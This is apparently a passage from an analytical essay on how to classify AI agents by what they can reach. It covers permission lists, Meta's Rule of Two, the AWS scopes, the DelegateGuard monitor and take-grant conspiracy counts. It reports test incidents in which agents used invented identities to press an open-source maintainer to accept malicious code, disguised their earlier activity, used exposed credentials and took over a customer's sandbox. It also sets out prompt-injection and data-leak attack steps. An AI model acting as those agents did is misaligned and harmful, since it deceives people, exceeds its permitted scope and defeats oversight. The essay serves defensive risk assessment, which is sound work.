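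Even in favourable conditions, only 48% of people who started out opposed to a position ended up supporting it after talking to an AI, compared with 24–34% for the groups of human persuaders. The study is good evidence that an AI can be more persuasive than a person. But a human fraudster with an email account can already try to persuade the clerk, and the study does not show that persuasion gives an AI access to anything a person could not reach.

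### A maintainer who refused

AISI's *Incident Report* describes an attempt to use persuasion outside an experiment. In July 2026 the institute was testing seven models on simulated networks. It had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, and had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber activity. Citing the institute's longer technical report, the legal news service Out-Law says nobody had explicitly told the agents what they were prohibited from doing online.

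In the most serious case, an agent running on Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a publicly used open-source project. The agent researched the project's maintainers, who decide which changes to accept, and used several invented identities to press one maintainer to approve its change. When somebody challenged the proposal in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered starting again under a new name. The maintainer refused to approve the change.

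The agent also sent people files and messages, hoping that they or their AI coding tools would run its code. One recipient was suspicious enough to open the code only in an isolated environment built for that purpose. AISI's security team noticed unusual traffic on 28 July and ended all the runs within an hour of the alert. AISI has found no resulting harm, though some of the actions had a limited effect on real systems.

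The agent therefore reached the maintainer but did not get the approval, and the project's users were safe because one person checked the change carefully. The arrow from the Assistant to the clerk represents the same situation, in which contact is easy but the outcome depends on the other person. We can't tell from one refusal how often maintainers refuse, and AISI considers that in several cases only human vigilance kept an agent from succeeding.

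Agents can leave behind material that extends the reach of later agents. One agent posted public offers to collaborate, with instructions for reusing the accounts it had created, and later agents found and used them. Similarly, at OpenAI on 19 July, agents running on a different model recovered key material from the earlier attack and used it to regain administrator access to the package store. An access graph drawn before the first agents ran would not have shown the access that later agents gained.

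### Accounts, computing and money

The objection also covers paid services. In most of the incidents involving these, agents got what they needed without paying or failed to pay.

To publish its package, Mythos 5 needed a registry account, which required an email address. The email provider it tried required a phone number. The agent looked for a free phone service but found none, then tried several ways to get money to buy a number, all of which failed. Finally, it looked for another email provider, found a free one that would accept it, and opened the registry account with an address from there.

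The phone requirement worked as an identity check, and the agent could not get past it without money. It still reached its goal by using another provider that required less. One company's check can permanently stop an agent only if the agent has no substitute for what that company supplies. The agents at Hugging Face wanted data that they expected to find on that platform, so they could not switch to another one when account creation failed. They used other people's credentials instead.

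They obtained computing in a similar way. Modal, a cloud provider, rents out sandboxes in which customers can run code. One customer had left an application open to the internet without a login, and the agents took it over and used it as a base for the attack. Modal's own platform was not breached. Because the agents used computing that the customer had rented, a limit on their own spending would not have prevented this.

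The Assistant in the invented company has a $200 spending limit, so it could probably have bought the phone number. It might also hire a contractor, which Mythos 5 could not do without money. But the failed attempt to buy a number does not show whether a contractor would take the job, or whether a provider would rent computing to the Assistant without checking who was behind the order. A card clearly removes some obstacles, but these incidents provide much more evidence about flawed systems than about how much more a card lets an agent do.

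### Tests and ordinary use

All these agents were being tested, but their effects were real and nobody had asked for them. The incidents are therefore stronger evidence than a simulated attack would be, but weaker evidence than the same conduct by a deployed agent.

The test conditions probably mattered a good deal. Anthropic says the safeguards on its publicly available models would have blocked what its agents did, and OpenAI says something similar about its production systems. Both companies have an interest in that conclusion. METR's investigators did not examine the question, but thought OpenAI's usual filters would probably have stopped many of the actions.

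Mistaken beliefs explain some of the agents' conduct. Mythos 5 wrote in its reasoning that publishing the package would be wrong on the real internet, then persuaded itself that the internet was simulated. AISI has found mixed evidence about whether its agents understood that they were dealing with real people. Mistaken beliefs do not explain the attack on Hugging Face, because Wijk and colleagues found that agents recognised it as unethical and outside their task but joined anyway.

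OpenAI's report describes two earlier cases in which agents tried to get around obstacles during training, on tasks unrelated to security. On 8 May 2026, an agent had to complete a spreadsheet using linked files that it could not open because it had no internet access. It tried to get out through the package store and failed. Five days later, another agent, which did have internet access, used somebody's exposed Hugging Face credential to search for a missing protein database file. A security test might also make agents treat every obstacle as something to break, but these cases count against that as a full explanation.

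These were still training runs. AISI sees no clear indication of similar activity outside testing, and none of the incidents described here involves a deployed agent doing ordinary work with its normal safeguards. This is only somewhat reassuring, because such incidents can go unnoticed. Anthropic discovered its earliest incidents, which dated from April, only when it went looking for them in July. The two affected organisations it had managed to contact had not noticed anything.

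### Some target, or a particular one

In Anthropic's tests, agents that could not reach their assigned target reached a different one. The objection's third step holds that chains lead to almost any resource, but much of the evidence, including this result, shows only that they lead to some resource. An assessor usually asks about a particular resource. The company wants to know whether the Assistant could change the bank details of the company's suppliers, and evidence that an agent could find a badly defended accounts department somewhere on the internet does little to answer that.

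Hugging Face is the best counterexample, because agents set out to get into that particular company and succeeded. But they used credentials that others had left exposed, and about 700 agents were sharing what they found. Agents also sought the maintainer's approval and the money for a phone number, but got neither. They looked for a general way to fool the ExploitGym scorer too, and Wijk and colleagues saw no sign that they found one.

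However, none of these failures removes an arrow. Another maintainer, for example, might have approved the change. The evidence therefore supports the claim that agents have reached many things, including some that nobody had thought to list. The claim that they can reach everything still only describes what an analyst cannot rule out, and in that sense no number of failures could refute it.

AISI's test offers the most useful comparison for sorting agents. Its seven models had the same internet access, so a closure would have given them all the same label. AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of its 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs, and the remaining five models took none in 44 runs combined. The numbers are small and come from one kind of task, but they suggest that the models differ in ways a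 closure cannot capture.

The access that operators meant to give was no better a guide to what happened. OpenAI's agents had a package store and were supposed to have no internet connection, yet they gained administrator-level access inside another company. AISI's agents had access to the open internet, and AISI found no resulting harm. Part of the explanation must be that OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents, some of them for days, while AISI's test consisted of 122 runs. A list of what each agent was allowed to use would not show how many agents ran or for how long.

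## Classifying agents by declared permissions

Several published schemes for classifying agents start from a list of what each agent may use. In the pure form of this approach, the operator lists the tools, data, accounts and network destinations it has granted an agent, and that list alone determines the agent's tier. Two agents with the same list get the same tier, even if one runs on a much more capable model. The tier also doesn't depend on what other people or programs might do in response to the agent.

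For the company's four agents, the lists might look like this:

| Agent | Tools and accounts | Data | Network destinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summariser | Folder reader | One folder | None |
| Bookkeeper | Accounting system, with write access | Accounts, including suppliers' bank details | One supplier's interface |
| Researcher | Browser that can submit forms | None of the company's own | Any website |
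| Assistant | Browser, email account, payment card ($200 limit) | Its mailbox | Any website, any email address |

Only the Bookkeeper's list includes the right to change a supplier's bank details, which is the protected outcome. If the assessor labels each agent "yes" or "no" according to whether its list includes that right, the label carries 0.81 bits. This equals the most the closure carried, but the label singles out the Bookkeeper instead of the Summariser.

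Write P for the effects an agent can cause directly with its listed permissions. If the permissions are real and stay in force, P fits at the small end of Miller's ordering:

P ⊆ EA ⊆ BA ⊆ TA.

An assessor can use a list of declared permissions to confirm that an agent can reach something, but not to rule it out, because the list omits some of what the agent can reach. A closure includes things the agent can't reach, so an assessor can use it only to rule things out.

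### The case for a list

An assessor can check every entry on a list of declared permissions. The Bookkeeper's list has only a few, and the assessor can compare each with the access records of the system concerned. Two assessors who do this should reach the same result, which is much less likely if each draws an access graph that includes people.

People can also dispute an entry, for example by asking why an agent that records invoices needs to change bank details. If nobody has a good answer, the company can remove that right and lower the tier. The tier depends on things the company controls. AWS recommends putting fixed controls on an agent's tools, operations and data, outside the agent itself, because nobody can bypass such controls by manipulating the model.

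Somebody also granted each entry. If the Bookkeeper misuses its write access, the company can find out who approved that access and why. It is harder to say who is responsible for the path from the Assistant through the clerk, because one manager gave the Assistant an email account, another gave the clerk the right to edit the accounts, and both decisions were reasonable.

A list of declared permissions changes only when somebody changes a grant, so the company knows when to reassess, unlike with a closure, which can change when two outside parties connect their systems. But an entry on the list can stay the same while the tool it refers to changes. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) warns that a changing integration can introduce unsafe behaviour, and advises operators to review updates as well as new capabilities.

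Classifying an agent by its declared permissions assumes that some system stops the agent from doing anything not on the list. In *Delegation Without Trust*, Dantuluri and Sundi (2026) looked for such a system in three popular frameworks for building agents, testing LangGraph and inspecting the code of CrewAI and AutoGen. None of the three restricts an agent's tool calls by default, so an agent hijacked by hostile text can make calls outside its task unless the developer has added a check. Dantuluri and Sundi work for a company that sells such checks, but they cite independent work that reached a similar conclusion about LangGraph.

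### Authority that stops at the first step

Programming-language research offers a principled reason to stop counting at the first step. *A Capability-Based Module System for Authority Control* (Melicher, Shi and colleagues, 2017) describes a way to limit what each module, or separately written part of a program, can do. A module can use a sensitive resource only if it holds a capability for that resource. It receives capabilities when the program creates it, or later when another module delegates them. A reviewer can tell from a module's interface which capabilities pass in and out, without reading the code behind it.

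Melicher and colleagues define authority non-transitively. Suppose a logging module has full access to the file system but only lets other modules add a line to a log. Under a transitive definition, any module that can use the logger has authority over every file, because the logger does. Under the non-transitive definition, that module has authority only over the logger. The logger therefore counts as a restricted version of the file system, which is what the programmer wrote it to be. This use of "authority" is close to what Miller and Shapiro call permission.

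For software, the transitive definition would produce a small case of saturation. Every module that could write to the log would get the same label as a module with access to the whole file system, so the label would not show when programmers had used a wrapper to limit a module's access.

On the graph, the clerk and the logger both sit between a requester and a sensitive resource. But the logger offers a single operation, while the clerk accepts any text in its inbox and can take any action on the accounts that its job allows. An operator who stops counting at the clerk treats it as a wrapper that blocks every improper request, but one in twenty of the Assistant's improper requests gets through.

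Software wrappers can fail in this way too. A logger that carried out commands hidden in the lines it received could have the same interface as one that only recorded them. Stopping at the first step is reasonable if somebody has checked the software or person there. Non-transitive authority makes this check a separate job, and nobody can complete it for a person.

### Hints on individual tools

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard for connecting agents to tools, which run on servers that anyone can publish. Since March 2025 its specification has let a server describe each tool with "annotations". In a post on the protocol's own blog, Model Context Protocol (2026) explains the four that bear on risk:

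| Annotation | What it indicates | Value if the server leaves it out |
|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool changes nothing | False |
| `destructiveHint` | Its changes may destroy something, as opposed to only adding | True |
| `idempotentHint` | Repeating a call with the same inputs is safe | False |
| `openWorldHint` | It deals with an open world of external entities, not a closed domain | True |

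The first three hints mostly help the client, the software the agent runs in, decide whether to ask for confirmation before a call. The open-world hint also matters after the call, because the result may contain text written by outsiders. The meaning of this hint depends on the deployment, because "external" could mean outside the company's network or only outside the machine.

The Summariser's folder reader would be read-only and closed-world. The Bookkeeper's tool for editing the accounts would be closed-world but destructive, since it can overwrite bank details. The Assistant's email tool would be open-world, but sending a message only adds something, so its developer could honestly mark it non-destructive. If an email then leads the clerk to overwrite the bank details, the annotation is still correct, because it describes only what the tool itself does.

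The specification calls all of these hints because a server can label its tools falsely. A tool marked read-only might delete files, so clients must not rely on annotations from untrusted servers. The post advises developers who need a guarantee to use network controls or sandboxing instead.

It also concedes that nobody can judge a tool on its own. A tool that searches email is more dangerous if the agent has another tool that can send the results out. The programmer Simon Willison calls the worst combination the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. An attack on an agent with all three goes like this:

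1. An outsider puts instructions in something the agent will read, such as a calendar event.
2. The agent reads the event and mistakes the instructions for its user's.
3. It collects private data.
4. It sends the data to the outsider.

Researchers have demonstrated this with a malicious calendar event, an MCP calendar server and a tool that runs code. Users often combine tools from several servers, and each server describes only its own tools. The protocol's latest revision, announced on 28 July (Model Context Protocol, 2026), also removes protocol-level sessions, so each request travels separately. The client has to keep track of which tools are combined. Several open proposals would add annotations to help with this, for example to mark tools that return secrets or untrusted output.

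### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns a similar combination into a rule for whole agents. It lists three properties:

- A: the agent can process untrustworthy inputs.
- B: it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change state or communicate externally.

An agent may have at most two of these within a session. If it needs all three, it must not operate autonomously, and a person or another reliable check must supervise it. Meta intends the rule to apply until developers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, which is the insertion of hostile instructions into what an agent reads.

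An assessor can apply the Rule of Two from a list of permissions, but the rule also accounts for a chain. Meta describes the attack as a path from A to B to C, in which an outsider acts on the agent, the agent uses its access, and the effect goes back out. Unlike a closure, the rule counts an arrow leading into the agent, because the danger comes from somebody else using the agent's permissions. It avoids saturation because it covers only one fixed pattern of three properties and ignores all other chains.

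The Researcher has A and C, like the web research assistant among Meta's examples, and passes as long as it has no private data. The Assistant reads strangers' messages (A), has a private mailbox (B), and can send email and spend money (C), so it needs supervision. The Bookkeeper has B and C, and also has A if the company doesn't trust the supplier's data.

The rule therefore separates the Researcher from the Assistant, which the closure could not do. But the company could follow one of Meta's remedies and leave the path to the bank details unchanged. Under that remedy, an email agent with A and B can comply by sending new messages only to trusted recipients. The clerk is a colleague and would surely be on the Assistant's list.

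Meta itself warns that the rule is not enough to protect against other threats, such as excessive privileges and agents' own mistakes, and that a design that satisfies it can still fail if a user approves a warning without reading it.

A single list for the whole agent can also be too coarse for applying the rule. Meta allows an agent to browse the internet with A and C, then switch permanently to internal systems after its external communication is turned off. Over its lifetime that agent has all three properties, but never in an order that completes the attack.

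### Scopes and limits

AWS combines permissions with human oversight. AWS's *The Agentic AI Security Scoping Matrix* defines "agency" as the actions a system is permitted and enabled to take, and "autonomy" as how far it decides and acts without human intervention. It sorts agents into four scopes:

- Scope 1 agents are in effect read-only and cannot change anything themselves.
- Scope 2 agents can make changes, but a person must approve every action of consequence.
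- Scope 3 agents act without further approval once a person has started the task.
- Scope 4 agents also start tasks themselves, in response to events.

AWS's example of a Scope 1 agent checks two people's calendars and suggests a meeting time, and a person then books the meeting. Under this scheme the agent has "no agency", yet the meeting goes into the calendar at the time it suggested. The Summariser has the same relationship to the clerk. The classification assumes that the person exercises judgement, so an agent whose suggestions people always accept gets the same scope as one whose suggestions they check.

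Approval also determines whether an agent falls in Scope 2 or Scope 3. According to AWS's guidance for the public sector, a Scope 2 agent proposes actions and a person approves each one before it happens. If the company made the clerk approve every change the Bookkeeper proposed, the Bookkeeper would move from Scope 3 to Scope 2. Requiring approval would be worthwhile, but its value would depend on how carefully the clerk read the requests.

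The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), is more a guide to limiting agents than a scale for ranking them. IMDA published the current version, 1.5, in May and updated it in June. According to FutureCIO's *Singapore unveils new Model AI Governance Framework for agentic AI*, the first of the framework's four dimensions asks organisations to choose suitable uses and limit agents' autonomy and their access to tools and data. The second calls for human approval at significant checkpoints. The government's announcement, MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, attributes new risks to agents' access to sensitive data and their ability to make changes, such as updating a customer database or making a payment.

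The second of these describes the Bookkeeper and the Assistant almost exactly. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore IMDA updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) reports that the framework's May update added practices and case studies on multi-agent systems, third-party agents and automation bias, which is people's tendency to trust automated output too readily. That bias is one reason the clerk might act on a bad summary from the Summariser, so an organisation that takes it into account is already considering more than the list of permissions.

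The next table applies the schemes to the company's agents. It assumes that an employee starts each agent, that the agent then works without asking for approval, and that the folder and the supplier's data may contain text from outsiders.

| Agent | Open-world tools (MCP) | Meta's properties | AWS scope | Singapore's two sources of risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summariser | None | A, B | 1 | Sensitive data, if the folder holds any |
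| Bookkeeper | Supplier's interface | A, B, C | 3 | Both |
| Researcher | Browser | A, C | 3 | Changes, through web forms |
| Assistant | Browser, email, card | A, B, C | 3 | Both |

The AWS scopes separate the Summariser from all the other agents, exactly as the closure did without the Summariser's arrow. Meta's properties give three different labels, or 1.5 bits of information. They group the Bookkeeper and the Assistant as the two agents that need supervision, which is sensible for this company. But the rule does not take the clerk into account, and an agent with no private data could pass it and still be very good at persuading people.

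### What the list leaves out

The Researcher, the Assistant and the Summariser have no permission on the accounts, so each gets a "no" for the protected outcome. But each might still lead the clerk to make the change, so an assessor would be wrong to take any of the three labels as reassurance.

Even an agent's direct effects can go beyond what the author of a permission list intended. In an example from OpenAI, an agent that processes invoices notices that the company's document-signing subscription is about to lapse, and tries to renew it so that work can continue. Its permissions may cover the vendor and the amount, but renewing commits the company to a contract, which nobody asked the agent to do. OpenAI also warns that approved capabilities can combine to produce an unintended effect, and it distinguishes an agent's reachable surface from the harm still possible after controls. Lists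 can also overstate the differences between an agent's nominal modes, which *AuthorityLens* found can differ without changing what the agent can achieve.

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* helps explain these failures by separating two graphs. The delegation graph records who holds authority and who passed it on. The information graph records where content came from and where it can go. The review of 89 sources identifies "aggregation bounds", limits on what permitted actions can add up to, as one of the two main gaps in current designs. It places aggregation in the information graph, whereas a list of permissions mostly describes the delegation graph. The path through the clerk stays in the information graph until the last step, when the clerk uses their own right to edit the accounts.

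### Rights that can only shrink

Current research handles delegation between agents better than any other part of the problem. Two other designs from 2026, like Ibrahim and Li's, let an agent narrow the rights it passes to a helper but never widen them.

Dantuluri and Sundi built a broker that sits between agents and tools and issues a new, narrower credential at each hand-over. In 2,000 randomly generated scenarios, they compared it with the ordinary practice of passing along one broad credential. A compromised helper could take all 8,100 actions in the simulated environment with the broad credential, but an average of only 1.5 with the broker. They considered it more important that the broker's average depends on the helper's task and doesn't grow with the environment.

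This follows from the design, and the simulation included no live model, but it does confirm that the broker worked as intended. According to the same paper, MCP's authorisation specification does not require this kind of narrowing, even in its July 2026 revision.

Tran-Truong, Vo and colleagues (2026), in *DelegateGuard*, specify the narrowing more fully. Each grant records who holds it, its purpose, the labels of the data the holder may carry, the permitted operations, the permitted destinations (or "sinks") and how many further hand-overs it allows. A monitor outside the language model checks every action and every new grant. For a parent grant p and a child grant c, with L for labels, O for operations and S for sinks, the monitor requires

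L_c ⊆ L_p, O_c ⊆ O_p and S_c ⊆ S_p.

A child grant's purpose must also fall within its parent's, and the child must have fewer hand-overs left than the parent. Cancelling the parent grant disables every grant below it.

Along any chain of hand-overs, each set of destinations lies inside the one before it, so S_n ⊆ … ⊆ S_1 ⊆ S_0. Unlike an ordinary list of permissions, the permissions declared in the first grant therefore set an upper bound on everything that agents further down can do with the rights they receive. An assessor can read this bound from the first grant without tracing the chain, however long it is.

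DelegateGuard also improves on a plain list of permitted destinations by recording which data may go where. In five test attacks, an agent sent the wrong data to a listed destination. In another five, it kept sending data after someone had cancelled the task. The plain list permitted all ten attacks, while DelegateGuard blocked them. A table like the company's, with separate columns for data and destinations, has the same weakness as the plain list because it seems to permit every combination.

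### Destinations that outsiders can read

Narrowing an agent's permissions cannot make a permitted destination safe. Tran-Truong and colleagues prove this for any monitor that decides what to allow based on the holder, purpose, labels, operations, destinations and chain of grants, without checking the content or quantity of what the agent sends. If a destination is both authorised and externally observable, such a monitor will permit some execution that delivers secret content there.

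The proof is short:

1. Take a chain of grants that authorises a harmless message to a destination that outsiders can read.
2. Replace the harmless content with a secret, and keep the holder, purpose, operation, labels and destination the same.
3. The monitor does not look at content, so it makes the same decision and permits the message.
4. An outsider reads the secret.

The labels stay fixed in the second step, so the result covers secrets whose labels allow them to be sent to the destination and secrets whose labels the agent has dropped. Reliable labels would narrow the gap, but they can't close it where the job requires sending sensitive material to that destination.

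This problem arises in one of the paper's five test workflows, where an agent reviews code that contains an undisclosed security flaw and must post a comment that outsiders can read. In 45 attacks on a small open model, the agent leaked data 38 times with no monitor and nine times with DelegateGuard, all nine in the code-review workflow. In a related set of attacks, treating every legitimate destination as internal brought DelegateGuard's leaks to zero. A monitor that searched outgoing messages for the secret stopped every leak in the paper's comparison, but it also blocked four of five legitimate actions. Tran-Truong and colleagues conclude that such destinations need both kinds of control and an explicit process for deciding what may go out.

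The same reasoning applies to persuasion. If the company's monitor lets the Assistant send the clerk a routine question and does not check content, it also lets the Assistant send a forged request to change a supplier's bank details. Persuasion is in one respect harder to prevent than leakage. A leak requires a destination that outsiders can read, so the company can prevent leaks by keeping every destination internal, but that does not protect the clerk, who is already internal.

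### How much "email anyone" explains

Defenders of lists can reply that "email anyone" is an entry on the list, and a scheme can put every agent with that entry in a high tier. The company would mark the Assistant's email account and the Researcher's web forms as open-ended grants and treat both agents as high-risk, without drawing an arrow to the clerk.

DelegateGuard provides some evidence for giving destinations this extra weight. Tran-Truong and colleagues kept the monitor the same and deliberately introduced different mistakes into the initial grant. Adding one external destination for convenience let 30 of 45 attacks through, while adding data labels, an unused operation or further hand-overs let none through. The tests used templates and concerned leaks, so the exact numbers may not carry over to other harms. Still, the results suggest that a scheme should not simply count permissions.

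The reply depends on reachability, however. "Email anyone" is high-risk only because of what the recipients might do, and calling a destination externally observable describes who can read it. Whoever writes the rating scale has therefore followed the graph one step past the agent. They do this only once, and later assessors look up the entry. The list stays finite, and people can still check it and dispute the ratings.

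This limited borrowing may be enough for outcomes that any stranger could help bring about. It works less well for a particular outcome, such as a change to the bank details, because the breadth of a grant is a poor guide to what the agent can reach through it. A scheme that rates grants by breadth would put an agent that may email only the clerk in a low tier, even though that agent could have the same arrow to the clerk as the Assistant.

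Rating open-ended grants high can also bring saturation back, because most networked agents need at least one such grant to be useful. MCP's cautious defaults cause a similar problem, since they treat a tool without annotations as both destructive and open-world. Many servers ship without annotations, so a client that followed the defaults strictly would give a large share of tools the same label. Clients vary in how strictly they follow the defaults.

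To catch the agent that writes only to the clerk, the company has to ask who receives each agent's messages and what those people can do directly. It can answer this for its own staff from access records. These would show that the clerk, acting alone, can change the bank details, and the company could add this to the entry for every agent that can contact the clerk, including the Summariser. It has no such records for strangers, so nobody could fill in the entry for "anyone".

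## Limiting the number of steps or of cooperating parties

To ask who receives an agent's messages, and what those people can do directly, is to follow the access graph for two steps and stop. An assessor could turn this into a general rule by defining bounded-depth reach as everything within *k* edges of the agent. Writing R_k(A) for the reach of agent A,

R_0(A) = {A}, and R_k(A) = {A} ∪ R_{k−1}(B₁) ∪ R_{k−1}(B₂) ∪ …,

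where B₁, B₂ and so on are the nodes to which A has an arrow. The set grows with *k* until it equals the transitive closure.

In the company's graph, the Bookkeeper is one step from the supplier's bank details. The Researcher and the Assistant are two steps away, through the clerk, and so is the Summariser. The Assistant's other route, through a contractor, takes three steps. With *k* = 1, only the Bookkeeper reaches the protected outcome, and with *k* = 2, all four agents do. No value of *k* separates the Researcher from the Assistant, although the clerk complies with the Assistant's requests five times as often as the Researcher's.

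With a depth limit, being outside the set also no longer reliably shows that something is out of reach, as it does with the full closure, because something outside R_2 may be only three steps away. In Anthropic's tests, the malicious package went from the agent to a public registry, then to a security company's scanner, and then to that company's credentials. A limit of two steps would have missed the credentials. Being inside R_2 means little too, since R_2 still includes many things that will never happen.

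### How many steps there are depends on the drawing

The company's graph does not include the mail system. If the assessor adds it, the Assistant's path to the bank details has five steps, although the Assistant itself has not changed. The path runs through a mail server, the clerk's mail program, the clerk and the accounting program.

Miller and Shapiro explain why this happens: "Permission is relative to a frame of reference. Authority is invariant." An analyst first has to choose a frame of reference, which is a boundary between a base system that sets the rules and the programs that run on it. If the accounting program is the base, the Bookkeeper has permission to change the bank details and is one step away. If the base is the database underneath, only the accounting program has permission, and the Bookkeeper has authority that it exercises through the accounting program.

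The Bookkeeper can change the details in both frames, but it can do so in one step in only one of them. The closure doesn't have this problem, because adding a mail server to a path doesn't change the people and records at either end.

An assessor could compensate by choosing a larger *k* if every path grew in proportion, but some paths may grow more than others. Suppose the Bookkeeper's requests pass through two connecting programs that the clerk doesn't use. An assessor who knows these programs well might draw each as a node, but draw the clerk's mail and the clerk's access to the accounts as single arrows. The Bookkeeper would then be three steps from the bank details and the Assistant two, which reverses their order. An operator could also get a lower tier for an agent by routing its requests to the resource through a program that forwards all of them.

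A company could publish drawing rules to prevent this, for example that every program counts as a node and no machine does. Two assessors inside the company might then agree, but they would still have no reason to think that three steps under their rules meant the same as three steps under another company's.

### Distances are short

Even if assessors agreed on how to draw the graph, a depth limit would have to be very low to exclude much. In *Four Degrees of Separation*, Backstrom, Boldi and colleagues (2011) measured distances among all 721 million people active on Facebook in May 2011, who had about 69 billion friendship links. The average distance was 4.74 links. *The Anatomy of the Facebook Social Graph* (2011) reports that 99.6% of pairs were within six degrees of each other, so an assessor who set *k* at six would exclude almost nobody.

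An agent with an email account can need fewer steps than this, because it can write to people without an introduction. Anyone whose address it can find is one step away, and anything that person controls is two steps away.

Software is similar. *On the Impact of Micro-Packages* (2017) examined npm, the main public collection of JavaScript packages, as a network of 169,964 nodes linked by their dependencies. The average chain length was 5.89 and the longest chain had 20 links. Ignoring the direction of such links can make distances look too short. *Complex Dependencies in Large Software Systems* (2009) attributes to this the small-world effects that earlier studies had found in two other software collections, Debian and Maven. Direction is important here because tampering with a package affects the packages that depend on it, but usually not the ones it depends on.

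A request can fail to reach its target even when the path is short. Backstrom and colleagues describe the psychologist Stanley Milgram's experiment, in which 296 volunteers each tried to get a message to a stockbroker who lived near Boston, through personal acquaintances alone. Only 64 of the messages (22%) arrived, after passing through an average of 5.2 intermediaries. The volunteers didn't know the shortest path, and in most chains someone failed to pass the message on.

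A mail server forwards whatever it receives, so it adds a step to a path but hardly any obstacle, whereas each of Milgram's intermediaries could end a chain by doing nothing. This suggests counting only the parties who have to choose to act.

### Theft and conspiracy

The take-grant model's test for sharing assumes that everybody cooperates. In 1980, Snyder worked out how many parties must cooperate to transfer a right, and asked what happens when the right's owner will not give it away.

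One of his examples has four nodes. The owner, *s*, holds a right over a file, *q*, and the thief, *p*, wants it. The owner can grant rights to *p*. There is also a node *r*, and *s* and *r* each have a take right over the other. The theft goes like this:

1. *s* grants *p* the right to take from *r*.
2. *p* takes from *r* the right to take from *s*.
3. *p* takes from *s* the right over *q*.

Two parties act, *s* in the first step and *p* in the other two, while *r* does nothing. The owner never grants anyone the right over *q*, so the transfer meets Snyder's definition of theft, even though the owner has to take part. Snyder allows this because an owner might be duped into taking part, but he says a stricter definition, in which owners do nothing, is equally reasonable.

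The company's clerk could be in the same position. A clerk who refused every request to change bank details might still agree to share a folder that contains the clerk's password. Snyder's count includes the clerk because it covers everyone who has to act, not only those who knowingly approve the change.

For larger graphs Snyder gives a general method:

1. For each party that can act, list its access set, meaning the nodes it can pass rights to or get rights from without anyone's help.
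2. Join two parties with a line if their access sets overlap at a node through which a right could pass. An overlap where both can only take, or both can only give, does not count unless that node is itself one of the two parties.
3. Find the shortest path along these lines from a party who can deliver the right to the person who wants it, to a party who holds it or can take it from the holder.

Snyder proves that the number of parties on that path is the minimum number of conspirators.

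UC Davis' *Lecture 3, April 3* (2026), from a computer security course, gives an example in which a party *x* seeks the right to read *z*, which *e* already has. Four other nodes, *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*, lie in that order between *x* and *e*. The access sets of *x* and *b* overlap at *a*, those of *b* and *c* at *b*, and those of *c* and *e* at *d*. The shortest path is therefore *x*, *b*, *c*, *e*, so the transfer needs four conspirators. First *e* grants the right to *d*, and *c* takes it from *d* and grants it to *b*. Then *b* grants it to *a*, and *x* takes it from *a*.

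Six arrows join *x* to *z* in this example, but only four parties act. The nodes *a* and *d* hold the right for a while without having to do anything. Counting parties instead of steps therefore handles the case of the mail server, which can make a path longer without adding a party.

*Conspiracy and Information Flow in the Take-Grant Protection Model* (Bishop, 1996) extended the method from rights to information, which people can pass on without granting any rights. Bishop used it to narrow down who could have taken part in a theft. An investigator at the company might want to do the same after an incident.

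The assessor still has to decide what counts as a party. A finance team could be one party or ten, and an agent that starts three copies of itself could be one or four. But any disagreement would at least be about who makes decisions, which the company can settle by looking at how people work.

### What a coalition can guarantee

A closure shows that some behaviour by the other parties would lead to the outcome. A stronger claim is that the agent can bring about the outcome whatever the others do. Alur, Henzinger and Kupferman (2002), in *Alternating-Time Temporal Logic*, developed a logic that can express both claims and the cases in between. They call the first "collaborative possibility" and the second "adversarial possibility".

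They model a system as a game. At each step every player chooses a move, and the moves together determine the next state. For a set of players A, the formula

⟨⟨A⟩⟩ ◇ φ

means that the players in A have a strategy that is sure to make φ true eventually, however everyone else plays. If A contains all the players, nobody is left to resist, and the formula says only that φ is possible. If A is empty, it says that φ will happen no matter what anybody does.

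To check such a formula, an algorithm works backwards:

1. Start with the states in which φ is already true.
2. Add every state from which the players in A can choose moves that lead into the collected set, whatever moves the others choose.
3. Repeat until a round adds nothing new.

The coalition can guarantee φ if the starting state is in the final set. Suppose φ is a change to the supplier's bank details and the coalition A is the Assistant alone. The algorithm never adds the state in which the Assistant's email is in the clerk's inbox, because the clerk can ignore the email and the details then stay the same. If A contains both the Assistant and the clerk, the algorithm does add that state, because the coalition then controls the clerk's moves.

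| Coalition | Can it guarantee the change? |
|---|---|
| Bookkeeper | Yes |
| Clerk | Yes |
| Assistant and clerk | Yes |
| Assistant | No |
| Researcher | No |
| Assistant, Researcher and Summariser | No |

The clerk can force the change without the Assistant, because the clerk already has all the rights it requires. The Assistant contributes only a reason to use them. A measure based on the smallest coalition able to produce the change would therefore count only the clerk and leave out the Assistant. To assess the Assistant, the company has to count the parties who must act on a chain that starts with the Assistant, just as Snyder counts from the party who wants the right. Here there are two, the Assistant and the clerk.

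As a label, the guarantee is as coarse as the closure. Everything that depends on another person's free choice gets a "no", so only the Bookkeeper gets a "yes", as with declared permissions. The Assistant's "no" is also easy to misread, because one email in twenty works even though the Assistant can't force the clerk to do anything.

The algorithm takes time proportional to the number of possible transitions in the game, but the number of states usually grows exponentially with the size of the system's description. The basic version also assumes that every player can see the whole state of the game, which for a clerk would include which emails are forged. Alur and colleagues show that when players have only partial information, no algorithm can check such formulas in general.

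### Separation of duty

If one clerk can make a dangerous change alone, the traditional remedy is to require a second person. This is called separation of duty, and accountants had long practised it when Clark and Wilson described it for commercial computing in 1987. Later researchers found that fixed permissions may not be enough to enforce it. For example, an employee can safely have permission both to enter changes and to confirm them, as long as nobody confirms their own entries, so the system has to record who entered each change.

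Suppose the company requires a manager to confirm every change to a supplier's bank details, including the Bookkeeper's. The table shows the number of parties who must act, including the agent.

| Agent | Without the manager's confirmation | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Bookkeeper | 1 | 2 |
| Summariser | 2 | 3 |
| Researcher | 2 | 3 |
| Assistant | 2 | 3 |

An ordinary access graph would not show this improvement, because it can't represent joint requirements. The count of parties correctly rises by one for each agent.

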